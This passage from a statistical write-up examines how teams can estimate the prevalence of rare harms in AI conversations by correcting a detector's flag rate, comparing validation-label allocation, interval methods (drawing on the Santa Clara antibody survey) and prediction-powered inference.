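$$m_0 \approx \frac{3}{\delta\,\theta J}$$

clean negatives. For a harm at 0.1%, a recall of 90% and $\delta$ = 20%, that is about 17,000, even if the detector never makes a false alarm. This number grows with $1/\theta$ instead of $1/\theta^2$, which is the best that a team can hope for.

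A detector's false-positive rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If $f$ is 0.01%, a set of 30,000 negatives will produce no false positives only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of no false positives, $f$ would have to be about one in 285,000.

Typical validation sets fall far short of these numbers. For example, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. In three of the six categories (payment fraud, romance scams and gambling harm), the service flagged none of the harmless English messages. But each category had only 115 to 118 of these messages, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate extended to 3.2%. (The rule of three gives 2.6%. Tuzhykov used the Wilson interval, which is two-sided and has a somewhat higher upper limit.) At a false-positive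 rate of 3.2% and a prevalence of 1%, only about one flag in five would be correct.

One of the three zeros changed when Tuzhykov sent the same messages to the same version of the service again. The service flagged one harmless message about romance in that second run and none in a third. The harmless messages were synthetic and deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the false-positive rate is probably lower on ordinary traffic than on the test set. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure it on their own traffic. The company that commissioned the study was working for the vendor, which corrected factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control.

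Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to benchmarks on which a model produces no harmful output. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favors a low rate $f_{\text{low}}$ over a higher rate $f_{\text{high}}$. The answer is the likelihood ratio

$$\left(\frac{1-f_{\text{high}}}{1-f_{\text{low}}}\right)^{m_0}.$$

A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is barely any evidence. The same formula works for false positives. A detector would have to flag none of about 23,000 negatives to make a false-positive rate of 0.02% ten times less likely relative to 0.01%.

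#### Using prior knowledge about the detector

A team usually knows something about a detector before validating it, and a Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a baby, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test had produced no positive results in 13,000 earlier newborns. If its false-positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder, but if the rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the probability was only 1.7%.

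Smith and colleagues started from a prior distribution with a mean false-positive rate of one in 1,000. It carried as much weight as one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests, so after 13,000 clean tests the mean fell to one in 14,000, and Casey's probability of having the disorder was 5.3%. A more confident prior with the same mean left the rate at one in 2,300. (Casey turned out to be healthy.)

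In such an analysis, a prior as informative as n labels reduces the number of labels needed by about n. To avoid labeling a substantial part of the 1.25 million negatives in the running example, a team would need a prior equivalent to several hundred thousand labels, which would be hard to defend for a new detector.

The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate of $f$. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using 95% limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. In prevalence estimation, a high $f$ is the optimistic assumption, because the correction then attributes more flags to false alarms. For example, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.01% might flag none of 1,000 negatives. If its overall flag rate is 0.1%, using the upper limit of 0.3% as $f$ gives a prevalence estimate of −0.22%.

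### Dividing labels between negatives and positives

So far we have taken recall as known, but positives need labels too. For a fixed total of $m_0 + m_1$ labels, the aim is to minimize

$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2r(1-r)}{m_1}.$$

At the best split, moving one label from either group to the other leaves the sum unchanged. This happens when each numerator divided by the square of its sample size is the same, so

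$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{(1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{\theta\sqrt{r(1-r)}}.$$

The best ratio of negatives to positives is about 330 to 1 for the 1% detector. It falls to about 105 to 1 for the 0.1% detector, because a lower $f$ leaves less to learn from the negatives. At the best ratio, the 1% detector needs about 3,800 positives and 1.25 million negatives for a relative standard error of 10%.

Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule for language-model judges. In the notation used here, it is

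$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-r}}.$$

The rule replaces the unknown prevalence with the flag rate, which a team can observe before labeling anything. For the 1% detector, it gives a ratio of about 29 to 1, less than a tenth of the correct ratio.

Lee and colleagues derive the rule for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. The flag rate approximates the prevalence only if false alarms are few compared with real cases. A specificity of 99% is too low for that here. The flag rate is eleven times the prevalence, which accounts for nearly all the discrepancy. For the 0.1% detector, the rule gives 53 to 1, half the correct ratio. At $f$ = 0.01%, false alarms and missed cases happen to cancel out, and the rule gives 32 to 1, close to the correct 33 to 1.

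If all labels cost the same, a split of 29 to 1 needs only about 3% more labels than the best split for the same precision. Any ratio between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 needs less than 0.5% more, while an even split needs twice as many. But the rule would have the team collect 43,000 positives instead of 3,800, which is a serious mistake if positives are hard to find.

#### A pilot sample first

Since nobody knows $f$ and $r$ in advance, Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot. Their algorithm works as follows:

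1. Label a few items of each class, such as 10 negatives and 10 positives, and run the judge on them.
2. Estimate both error rates, after adding one correct and one incorrect judgment to each group so that neither estimate can be zero.
3. Put these estimates and the flag rate into the rule, and divide the total label budget accordingly, keeping at least the pilot number in each class.

Simulations of the algorithm used 1,000 unlabeled items and 200 labels, and varied the true share of correct answers from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. In the main setting, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The algorithm produced shorter intervals than an even split of the labels did, including with other error rates and with 500 labels.

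The lowest nonzero share in these simulations was 5%, fifty times the prevalence in the running example. Even at 5%, the rule gives too few negatives, about 3.5 per positive compared with 29 from the exact formula. By the variance formula, with unlimited unlabeled items, the rule shortens the interval by about 20% relative to an even split, and the exact ratio would shorten it by 27%.

For rare harm, a pilot of 10 negatives gives almost no information about $f$. The 1% detector flags none of them 90% of the time, and the 0.1% detector flags none 99% of the time. When a detector flags none, the algorithm estimates a false-positive rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. If each detector also catches nine of the 10 positives, the algorithm chooses 64 negatives per positive for the 1% detector and 372 for the 0.1% detector, although the 1% detector should have the higher ratio. Both splits still need less than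 2% more labels than the best ones, so a rough guess at the prevalence would probably work as well as the pilot.

Keeping the negatives at pilot size is risky. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, the paper estimated the judge's specificity from three human-labeled negatives, so each false positive would raise the estimate of $f$ by 33 percentage points. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main results.

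### Dividing effort between validation and traffic

In medical surveys, testing one more person can cost as much as testing one more validation sample. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen by reducing uncertainty*, asked how to use a limited supply of tests for a new disease. In one example, 75 of the 500 people surveyed tested positive. Increasing the number of validation tests from 100 to 200 shortened the interval for the prevalence by 24% without surveying anyone else.

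They then looked for the best way to divide 1,000 tests, assuming a prevalence of 15%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%. They found that about a third of the tests should go to validation, with at least twice as many negatives as positives. The variance formula gives nearly the same answer. When each test costs the same, each sample size should be proportional to the square root of its numerator in the formula, which here means about 700 tests for the survey, 230 for negatives and 70 for positives.

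With the 1% detector and a harm at 0.1%, the same calculation would put 51% of the items into the traffic sample, 49% into negatives and 0.15% into positives. The traffic and the negatives get almost equal shares because their numerators, $p(1-p)$ and $f(1-f)$, are nearly the same.

Larremore and colleagues also point out that survey results give information about the test's error rates. If a test wrongly flags 5 of 100 negatives but only 10 of 1,000 people in the survey test positive, its true false-positive rate is probably below 5%. For rare harm, this helps only to catch large errors in the estimate of $f$. A flag rate of 1.089% shows that $f$ can't be much above 1.09%, but it could come from a false-positive rate of 1% with harm at 0.1%, or from a slightly higher false-positive rate with no harm.

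#### When the samples have different costs

Running a detector on a conversation costs much less than paying someone to read it. Larremore and colleagues leave costs out, but the adjustment is simple. If one item in sample $j$ costs $c_j$ and its numerator in the variance formula is $a_j$, the best sample size is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_j}{c_j}}.$$

The number of unlabeled conversations to collect per labeled negative grows only with the square root of the cost ratio. If a human label costs 400 times as much as running the detector, the team should collect about 21 unlabeled conversations for every labeled negative. *Combining multiple observational data sources to estimate causal effects* (2018) gives the same rule for main and validation samples in causal studies.

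*Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) shows that the size of the validation set limits how precise a survey can be. A planned survey in China would screen people with a questionnaire that correctly classified 86% of people with depression and 86% of people without it. The existing validation study had 28 people with depression and 1,017 without it (the negatives). Liu wanted a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points, but with that validation set the interval could never be narrower than ±2.9 points, however many people took part. The negatives account for 97% of the variance behind this limit, and reaching the target would take at least 2,200 of them.

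Liu then chose all three sample sizes together, assuming that each validation participant cost five times as much as a survey invitation. The resulting design had 21,708 invitations, 240 positives and 4,538 negatives, and it reached the target width in 53% of simulations. A design with nearly the same budget but the original validation set reached it in 0.03%. When Liu put four times as much weight on precision, which doubles every sample size, all 10,000 simulations reached the target.

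#### When positives are expensive

Positives usually take far more work to collect than negatives because somebody has to find them. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* tabulates sample sizes for medical tests. When 5% of people have the disease, estimating a sensitivity of 50% with an interval five points wide takes 31,480 participants, while estimating a specificity of 95% with the same width takes 352. Most participants don't have the disease, so they don't count toward the estimate of sensitivity.

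The estimated prevalence of a rare harm is much less sensitive to recall than to the false-positive rate, so a team can label fewer positives. If a positive costs $k$ times as much as a negative, the best ratio of negatives to positives rises by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. With $k$ = 100, the 1% detector should have about 3,300 negatives per positive. A relative standard error of 10% then takes 390 positives and 1.28 million negatives. At equal costs it would take 3,800 positives and 1.25 million negatives, so the team labels about 3,400 fewer positives and 34,000 more negatives.

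The team can't keep reducing the number of positives. With 100 positives, the number of negatives required rises to 1.41 million. With 11 or fewer, the uncertainty in recall alone exceeds the 10% target, and the team would face the same kind of limit as Liu's survey, though here the cause would be too few positives.

All of this assumes that the team can collect positives and negatives separately. If it finds positives by reviewing random conversations, each positive takes about 1,000 reviews, but the other 999 yield negatives that the team needs anyway. A random sample with about 1,260 positives and 1.26 million negatives would reach the 10% target with 0.4% more labels than the best split. However, a team that had read that many random conversations could just count the harmful ones, and labeling only the conversations that the detector flags would take far fewer labels.

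## Can the confidence interval be trusted when few false positives are seen?

The sample sizes in the previous section come from a standard error. Turning a standard error into a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) assumes that the estimate's error follows a normal curve, which is a poor assumption when the detector has flagged only two or three labeled negatives. Statisticians publicly argued about the consequences in 2020, over an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California.

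### The Santa Clara survey

For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 people for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, recruiting them mainly through Facebook advertisements. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for test errors, the team estimated a prevalence of 2.49% to 4.16%. This implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and a death rate among the infected of only 0.12% to 0.2%.

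The evidence on the test's false-positive rate was thin. The preprint lists 371 pre-pandemic samples from the manufacturer, two of which tested positive, and 30 from Stanford, none of which did. That makes two false positives in 401 negative controls, the medical equivalent of labeled negatives. In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) instead count three false positives in 371 controls for the early data. They then repeat the analysis with a later set of 3,324 controls, 16 of which tested positive. Ioannidis and Bendavid worked on both this paper and the preprint.

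The table shows the correction and the variance formula applied to the unweighted survey, with control counts and a recall estimate (130 of 157 known cases) from Cai and colleagues.

| | 371 controls | 3,324 controls |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 3 | 16 |
| Estimated $f$ | 0.81% | 0.48% |
| Corrected prevalence | 0.85% | 1.24% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Share of variance from $f$ | 82.5% | 23.5% |
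| Share from the survey's flag rate | 17.2% | 74.2% |
| Share from recall | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Adding the later controls halved the standard error without any new survey participants. With only the early controls, more than four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so testing more residents would have helped little. Most of the variance that remained after the addition came from the survey itself.

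### The critics and the study team's reply

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter reanalyzed the survey and concluded that the data were consistent with the team's claims but also with an infection rate near zero. They argued that the survey had too few positive tests to rule out a rate of zero, given the uncertainty about the false-positive rate, though they didn't think the true rate was zero.

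The early controls produced three false positives in 371, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.3% for the false-positive rate. The survey's flag rate of 1.5% falls within that interval, so false alarms could account for all 50 positives.

Bendavid and colleagues had warned that their lower limit would include zero if the false-positive rate was above 2.1% (specificity below 97.9%). But this threshold applies to the weighted data, where weighting had raised the flag rate from 1.5% to 2.81% before the correction. In the raw data, a false-positive rate of 1.5% is enough for the lower limit to include zero.

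Gelman and Carpenter also thought that the preprint had applied the delta method incorrectly. The preprint's interval for the combined control data was 2.01% to 3.49%, or ±0.74 percentage points. By the variance formula, the two false positives in 401 controls alone contribute about ±0.8 points, so the published interval was too narrow even for the delta method.

The study team rightly answered the main objection by assembling results for 2,953 more controls. With 16 false positives in 3,324 controls, the upper end of an exact interval for $f$ is about 0.8%, well below the survey's 1.5% positive rate, so false positives can no longer explain all the positives.

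However, the added controls came from several sources, and pooling them assumes that the test has the same false-positive rate in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter's alternative is a hierarchical model that gives each control set its own specificity and estimates how much specificity varies between sets. With few sets, the answer depends strongly on the prior for this variation. They argued that simple pooling also involves a choice about the variation, because it assumes the variation is zero.

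Cai and colleagues ignored possible differences between the sets in their main calculation, but report that methods allowing for them gave similar results. Specificity estimates ranged from 99.5% to 99.8% depending on the method, which moves the corrected prevalence from 1.2% to 1.6%. They also suspect that most of the apparent false positives were real infections, because some control samples were collected during the pandemic.

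Differences between sets account for a larger share of the error as the number of controls grows, because adding controls from the same sets doesn't reduce this part of the error. If the false-positive rate varied between populations with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the standard error of the prevalence would be about 0.47 points instead of 0.30, even with all 3,324 controls. A team that assembles its labeled negatives from several old datasets has the same problem.

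### Why the normal approximation fails

For three false positives in 371 controls, the normal approximation puts the false-positive rate $f$ between −0.1% and 1.7%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low, since the exact interval extends to 2.3%. The true distribution is lopsided because a count can't go below zero, so when few false positives are expected, the count can exceed the expected number by much more than it can fall short of it. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) adds that such counts take only whole-number values, which a smooth curve can't approximate closely.

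A second problem is that the errors in the estimate and its standard error are linked. If a detector happens to flag unusually few negatives, $\hat f$ is too low and the prevalence estimate is too high. The standard error is calculated from the same $\hat f$, so it is also too small, and the interval is narrowest when the estimate overstates the harm.

The running example has one million conversations, 1,000 labeled negatives and 100 labeled positives. In 37% of repeated studies, the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags none of the negatives. The delta method then gives a 95% interval of about 0.19% to 0.23%, although the true prevalence is 0.1%. Nearly all other outcomes give an interval that contains the true prevalence, so the coverage, which is the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true value, is about 63% instead of 95%.

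For the 1% detector, the delta interval covers the true prevalence about 93% of the time, but about nine in ten of the intervals that miss lie entirely above it.

### Five intervals for the same survey

The next table shows 95% intervals for the unweighted prevalence in Santa Clara. Cai and colleagues published the logit, bootstrap and exact intervals. The plain delta and Lang–Reiczigel intervals come from applying each method's formula to the same counts.

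| Method | 371 controls, 3 false positives | 3,324 controls, 16 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | −0.37% to 2.06% | 0.66% to 1.82% |
| Delta method, logit scale | 0.20% to 3.50% | 0.77% to 1.98% |
| Bootstrap | 0.00% to 1.93% | 0.66% to 1.84% |
| Exact | 0.00% to 2.06% | 0.68% to 1.87% |
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0.00% to 1.96% | 0.69% to 1.88% |

The choice of method makes little difference with 16 false positives, but with three, the logit interval differs from the others by excluding zero. This method calculates an interval for $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$ and converts the limits back into prevalences, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Zero corresponds to minus infinity on the logit scale, so the interval can never include it, and a lower limit above zero is therefore not evidence that the harm exists. The method also fails when the prevalence estimate is zero or negative, which happens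 often with rare harms.

The result for a single control can change whether the plain delta interval includes zero. DiCiccio and colleagues calculated an interval of 0.3% to 2.2% from two false positives in 401 controls. A third false positive among those controls would have moved the lower limit to −0.2%.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It draws new counts for the survey and both validation samples, using the observed rates as if they were true, and calculates the prevalence each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This can reproduce a lopsided distribution, but it relies on $\hat f$. If the detector flagged no negatives, it will flag none in any simulated sample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about $f$.

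*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a paper were similar, and the study corrected its judgments based on three false positives in 94 human-labeled negatives. With those counts, the variance formula gives an error of about ±4 percentage points in the corrected share of similar pairs. That may be acceptable for a common outcome, but it would make an estimate of a rare one useless.

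The exact method uses test inversion, testing every candidate prevalence and keeping those it doesn't reject. A candidate of 0.3%, for example, is compatible with many combinations of flag rate, recall and false-positive rate. Cai and colleagues test a fine grid of these combinations, with each rate limited to its 99.9% interval. For each combination, they simulate the survey and the validation studies many times and count how often the simulated estimate is at least as many standard errors from 0.3% as the real one. They reject the candidate only if this happens in fewer than 4.7% of the simulations for every combination on the grid. The limit is 4.7% instead of 5% to allow for the small chance that a true rate lies outside its 99.9% interval. Computing one interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer.

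### The Lang–Reiczigel adjustment

Lang and Reiczigel published a much simpler remedy in 2014, which Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, sets out in detail. It adds a few imaginary observations to each sample before applying the usual formulas. If the detector flagged $x_0$ of $m_0$ negatives, $x_1$ of $m_1$ positives and $x$ of $n$ unlabeled items, the adjusted rates are

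$$\tilde f = \frac{x_0+1}{m_0+2}, \qquad \tilde r = \frac{x_1+1}{m_1+2}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The negatives thus gain one imaginary false positive and one imaginary correct result. Putting the adjusted rates into the correction gives $\tilde\theta$, and the interval is

$$\tilde\theta + d \pm z\,\widetilde{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad d = 2z^2\left[\tilde\theta\,\frac{\tilde r(1-\tilde r)}{m_1+2} - (1-\tilde\theta)\,\frac{\tilde f(1-\tilde f)}{m_0+2}\right].$$

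The standard error comes from the variance formula, using adjusted rates and sample sizes. Any limit below zero is set to zero. The term $d$ is a small shift that partly corrects for the skew.

For the early Santa Clara controls, $\tilde f$ is 4/373, or 1.07%, instead of 0.81%. This widens the interval and lowers its center from 0.85% to 0.58%. The shift $d$ accounts for only 0.02 points of the change.

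The adjustment helps most when no false positives are seen, because $\tilde f$ can't be zero. In the running example, if the 0.1% detector flags none of the 1,000 negatives, the adjusted interval is 0% to 0.32%, compared with 0.19% to 0.23% from the delta method. The adjusted interval's coverage over all possible validation sets is above 99%.

That interval is wider than it needs to be, though. Even if the detector never made a false alarm, the prevalence would be only 0.21%. The adjusted interval extends well above this because it is still symmetric, so it includes values that would require $f$ to be negative.

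Hársfalvi's alternative, a profile likelihood interval, avoids this problem. It includes a candidate prevalence if some possible combination of $f$ and $r$ explains the data almost as well as the best fit. In one of Hársfalvi's examples, 51 of 2,971 house finches tested positive for a parasite. The test had been checked on only 20 uninfected birds and had flagged none of them. The Lang–Reiczigel interval is 0% to 5.3%, while the profile likelihood interval is 0% to 2.3%.

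### Bayesian intervals

Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, analyzed the Santa Clara survey, in which two of 401 controls were false positives. Uniform priors for the prevalence and the error rates gave an estimated prevalence of 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. A prior with an expected false-positive rate of about 1% gave 2.17%, with an interval from 0.27% to 3.63%. Baxter's figures are weighted to the county's population, which roughly doubles them, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above.

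With uniform priors, the distribution for the prevalence has a second peak at zero. The control data leave a probability of about 6% that the false-positive rate $f$ is above the survey's flag rate of 1.5%, and if it is, only prevalences close to zero are plausible. According to Baxter, the delta method misses the second peak because it depends only on the area around the best estimate.

But the peak is probably an artifact of Baxter's formula, which weights each possible value of $f$ by the control data alone. This leaves out the evidence from the survey, where a false-positive rate of 2.5% should have produced about 83 positives and only 50 were seen. In a joint analysis that uses the same uniform priors and includes this evidence, the density at zero prevalence is about a fifth of its maximum and rises steadily from there, with no second peak. Near-zero prevalences remain possible, but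 they aren't especially favored.

Letting the survey inform $f$ carries its own risk, as Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bayes goes bad*. They used a model of the kind Gelman and Carpenter proposed to estimate the prevalence of antibodies among Melbourne residents. Of 4,799 blood donors, 77 had tested positive, and the test had flagged three of 800 negative controls. Whenever the researchers added demographic variables to the model, the estimated prevalence fell further toward zero, even when they applied the model to the sample itself instead of the city's population.

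Simulations helped trace the cause to the weak priors on demographic effects. Each looked harmless, but together they implied a strong prior on prevalence, which grew stronger with every added variable. Three false positives were too little evidence to keep this from changing the model's specificity estimate, which in turn lowered its prevalence estimate. A team that breaks down a rare harm by topic, language and type of user in one such model could have the same problem, so it's worth checking whether the overall estimate drifts as the breakdown gets finer.

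### What simulations found

DiCiccio and colleagues tested 95% confidence intervals at values close to those of the Santa Clara survey. The delta method's intervals contained the true value only 90.4% of the time, and the bootstrap's 89.5%. Coverage fell sharply with fewer controls. They also tried projection, which combines separate intervals for the three rates. Its intervals almost always contained the true value, but they were 46% longer than the delta method's.

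Cai and colleagues varied the specificity while keeping the true prevalence at 1.2%. With 371 controls and a specificity of 99.6%, coverage was 88.6% for the delta method, 89.8% for the bootstrap and 98.2% for the exact method. With 3,324 controls, coverage stayed between 93% and 98% for all three methods. When participants had individual weights like those in Santa Clara, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 70.5% at 99.6% specificity. This matters for anyone who reweights a traffic sample before correcting it.

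The largest comparison is by Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. In about a million simulated datasets, the Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals had coverage near 95%, while the traditional intervals had coverage well below that. Three of the four traditional methods treated the error rates as known, so their low coverage isn't surprising. True prevalence ranged from 0% to 100%, so few of the datasets involved a rare condition.

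Hársfalvi reran the same 1,000 parameter settings and judged the Bayesian interval less favorably. Its coverage was below 93% in 7.7% of the settings and as low as 88.4% in one. The Lang–Reiczigel interval's coverage was below 93% in only 0.1% of them. In a separate set of 5,625 settings, with prevalences down to 0.5%, the profile likelihood interval had about the same coverage as Lang–Reiczigel and was 7.8% shorter on average when the prevalence was 2% or less. But without a special adjustment for counts of zero, its coverage could drop below 90% for very accurate tests.

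Tests of these methods on language-model judges haven't yet covered rare outcomes. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators using logit-scale intervals, but only for prevalences between 10% and 90%. The medical simulations go down to about 0.4%, which is four times the prevalence in the running example.

Intervals are also too narrow when labels come in groups, such as several conversations from one user. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated classifiers tested on several texts from each person. The ordinary normal interval covered the true value too rarely, even after a correction for this grouping. Adding imaginary observations also helped in this case. With 20 people, two methods reached 94.7% coverage: a version of this method that also adjusted for the small number of people, and a bootstrap that added imaginary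 counts and then resampled both people and texts.

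## When is it better to label deployment traffic directly?

A team that has human reviewers can measure prevalence without a detector. It draws $m$ random conversations from deployment traffic, has people label them, and reports the share they find harmful. If the labels are right, the only error comes from which conversations happened to land in the sample. The variance of the share is $\theta(1-\theta)/m$, so for a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ we need

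$$\varepsilon^2\theta^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = \frac{1-\theta}{\varepsilon^2\theta}.$$

For a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 labels, or ten months of full-time reading at one minute per conversation. The number of harmful conversations in the sample, here about 100, determines the precision. A relative standard error of 25% requires only about 16 harmful conversations, so about 16,000 labels.

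Correcting the flag rate to within the same 10% takes 1.25 million labeled negatives with the 1% detector and 124,000 with the 0.1% detector. For a single measurement, labeling deployment traffic directly therefore takes fewer labels than correcting either detector's flag rate.

The table compares three options for a label budget: leaving it unused and reporting the raw flag rate, labeling a validation set of negatives to correct that rate, and labeling traffic directly. It gives the root mean squared error of each in percentage points, assuming unlimited traffic, known recall, and a true prevalence of 0.1%.

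| Method | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate, $f$ = 1% | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Raw flag rate, $f$ = 0.1% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Correction, $f$ = 1% | 0.353 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Correction, $f$ = 0.1% | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Direct labeling | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The raw flag rate is the most accurate method only for the 0.1% detector with 1,000 labels, where every method's error is about as large as the prevalence.

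### Where the two costs cross

Dividing the cost of correction by the cost of direct labeling gives, for a rare harm,

$$\frac{m_0}{m} \approx \frac{f(1-f)}{\theta J^2},$$

so correction needs fewer labels only if

$$\frac{f(1-f)}{J^2} < \theta.$$

Both methods estimate a small share from a sample. Direct labeling estimates the share of conversations that are harmful, and correction estimates the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags. The method that estimates the rarer event has the smaller sampling error, apart from the penalty of $1/J^2$ for a detector that misses cases.

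With a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, both methods need the same number of labels when $f$ is 0.081%, or about one false alarm in 1,240 harmless conversations. The detector with $f$ = 0.1% is slightly above this rate and needs 24% more labels than direct labeling. A detector with $f$ = 0.01% needs about 12,300 negatives, an eighth as many labels as direct labeling.

The condition also has a handy form in terms of the positive predictive value. Correction wins if $v$ is above roughly $1/(1+r)$, which is 53% for a recall of 90% and 67% for a recall of 50%. So if most of a detector's flags turn out to be wrong, correcting its flag rate is a poor use of labels for a one-off measurement. (A validation set that serves many periods spreads its cost, which can reverse the result.)

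As the harm gets rarer, the number of labels needed rises faster for correction than for direct labeling, so correcting the detector with a 1% false-positive rate saves labels only when the harm's prevalence is above about 1.25%. Correction can still save labels at a very low prevalence if the false-positive rate is lower still. In the OpenAI self-harm example, with a true rate of 3.0 per 100,000 turns and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, direct labeling would take 3.3 million labels and correction 1.4 million.

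Statistical agencies face a similar choice when they use classifiers for tasks such as counting Dutch houses with solar panels from satellite images. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) works through a case in which the smaller class made up 2% of the population. The classifier recognized 94% of that class and wrongly assigned 3% of the other class to it. With 1,000 random labels, the root mean squared error was 2.8 percentage points for the raw count, 0.60 for the correction and 0.44 for direct labeling. The crossover predicts this order, since $f(1-f)/J^2$ is 3.5%, well above the smaller class's 2% share.

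Lee and colleagues derived a crossover for language-model judges that are equally accurate on both classes. If the judge is right with probability $q$ on each, and the judge can run on unlimited items, correction has the lower variance in large samples exactly when

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

A judge with $q$ = 99% is better than direct labeling when prevalence is between about 1% and 99%. At $q$ = 90%, that range narrows to between 17% and 83%, and below $q$ = 85.4%, direct labeling is better at every prevalence. For a harm with 0.1% prevalence, the judge must be right 99.9% of the time to improve on direct labeling.

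The assumption of equal accuracy makes this result misleading for harm detectors. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% easily beats direct labeling, although the formula seems to imply that its recall must also be 99.9%. The theorem's finite-sample version doesn't help either, because it applies only when a bound on the sampling error is smaller than the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1% and 95% confidence, that takes about 1.8 million labels.

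### Using the labels and the flags together

If the labels come from a random sample of deployment traffic, a team doesn't have to choose between counting them and correcting the flag rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

1. Run the detector on all the traffic to get the flag rate $\hat p$.
2. Label a random sample of $m$ conversations and note which ones the detector flagged.
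3. Score each labeled conversation +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 if the detector was right. The average score estimates how far the flag rate lies above the prevalence.
4. Subtract the average score from $\hat p$.

Suppose a team labels 10,000 conversations and finds 12 harmful ones. The 1% detector flagged 11 of them, along with 104 harmless conversations. The average score is (104 − 1)/10,000, or 1.03%. Subtracting that from the flag rate of 1.089% gives a prevalence of 0.059%.

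PPI is unbiased for any sample size and does not estimate $f$ or $r$. But the number of false alarms in such a sample typically varies by about ten in either direction, and ten extra false alarms lower the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, which equals the prevalence.

The tuned version, PPI++, reduces this noise. It starts from the harmful share of the labeled sample, $\bar y$, and adjusts it using the difference between the flag rate in all traffic and the flag rate in the sample, $\hat p_L$:

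$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_L).$$

If the sample happens to contain a higher share of flagged conversations than traffic does, it probably contains a little too much harm as well, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. Setting $\lambda$ = 0 gives direct labeling, and $\lambda$ = 1 gives ordinary PPI.

Chen and colleagues give the value that minimizes the variance. When the traffic is much larger than the labeled sample, it is

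$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)}.$$

This equals the harmful share of flagged conversations minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. In the sample above, that is 11/115 minus 1/9,885, or about 0.096. The sample's flag rate is 1.15%, so the estimate is 0.12% − 0.096 × 0.061%, or 0.114%.

Fiedler shows that the confusion-matrix correction fits the same formula with $\lambda = 1/\hat J$. For this sample it gives 0.053%. A multiplier above 1 makes sense when almost every flag marks real harm, but here only about one flag in twelve does, so the correction adjusts too much for a chance surplus of flags in the sample.

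#### How many labels the combination saves

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large random samples, PPI always has a lower variance than the correction unless the detector is perfect. They also proved that optimally tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance of any regular estimator. The correction does worse because it ignores how many of the labeled conversations were harmful. Kloos and colleagues had earlier found much the same for what official statisticians call the calibration estimator. It takes the harmful share that reviewers found among flagged and unflagged items and weights each by that group's share of all items. With two classes and plenty of traffic, it is the same as tuned PPI++. In Kloos and colleagues' 2% example, it had an error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.44 for direct labeling.

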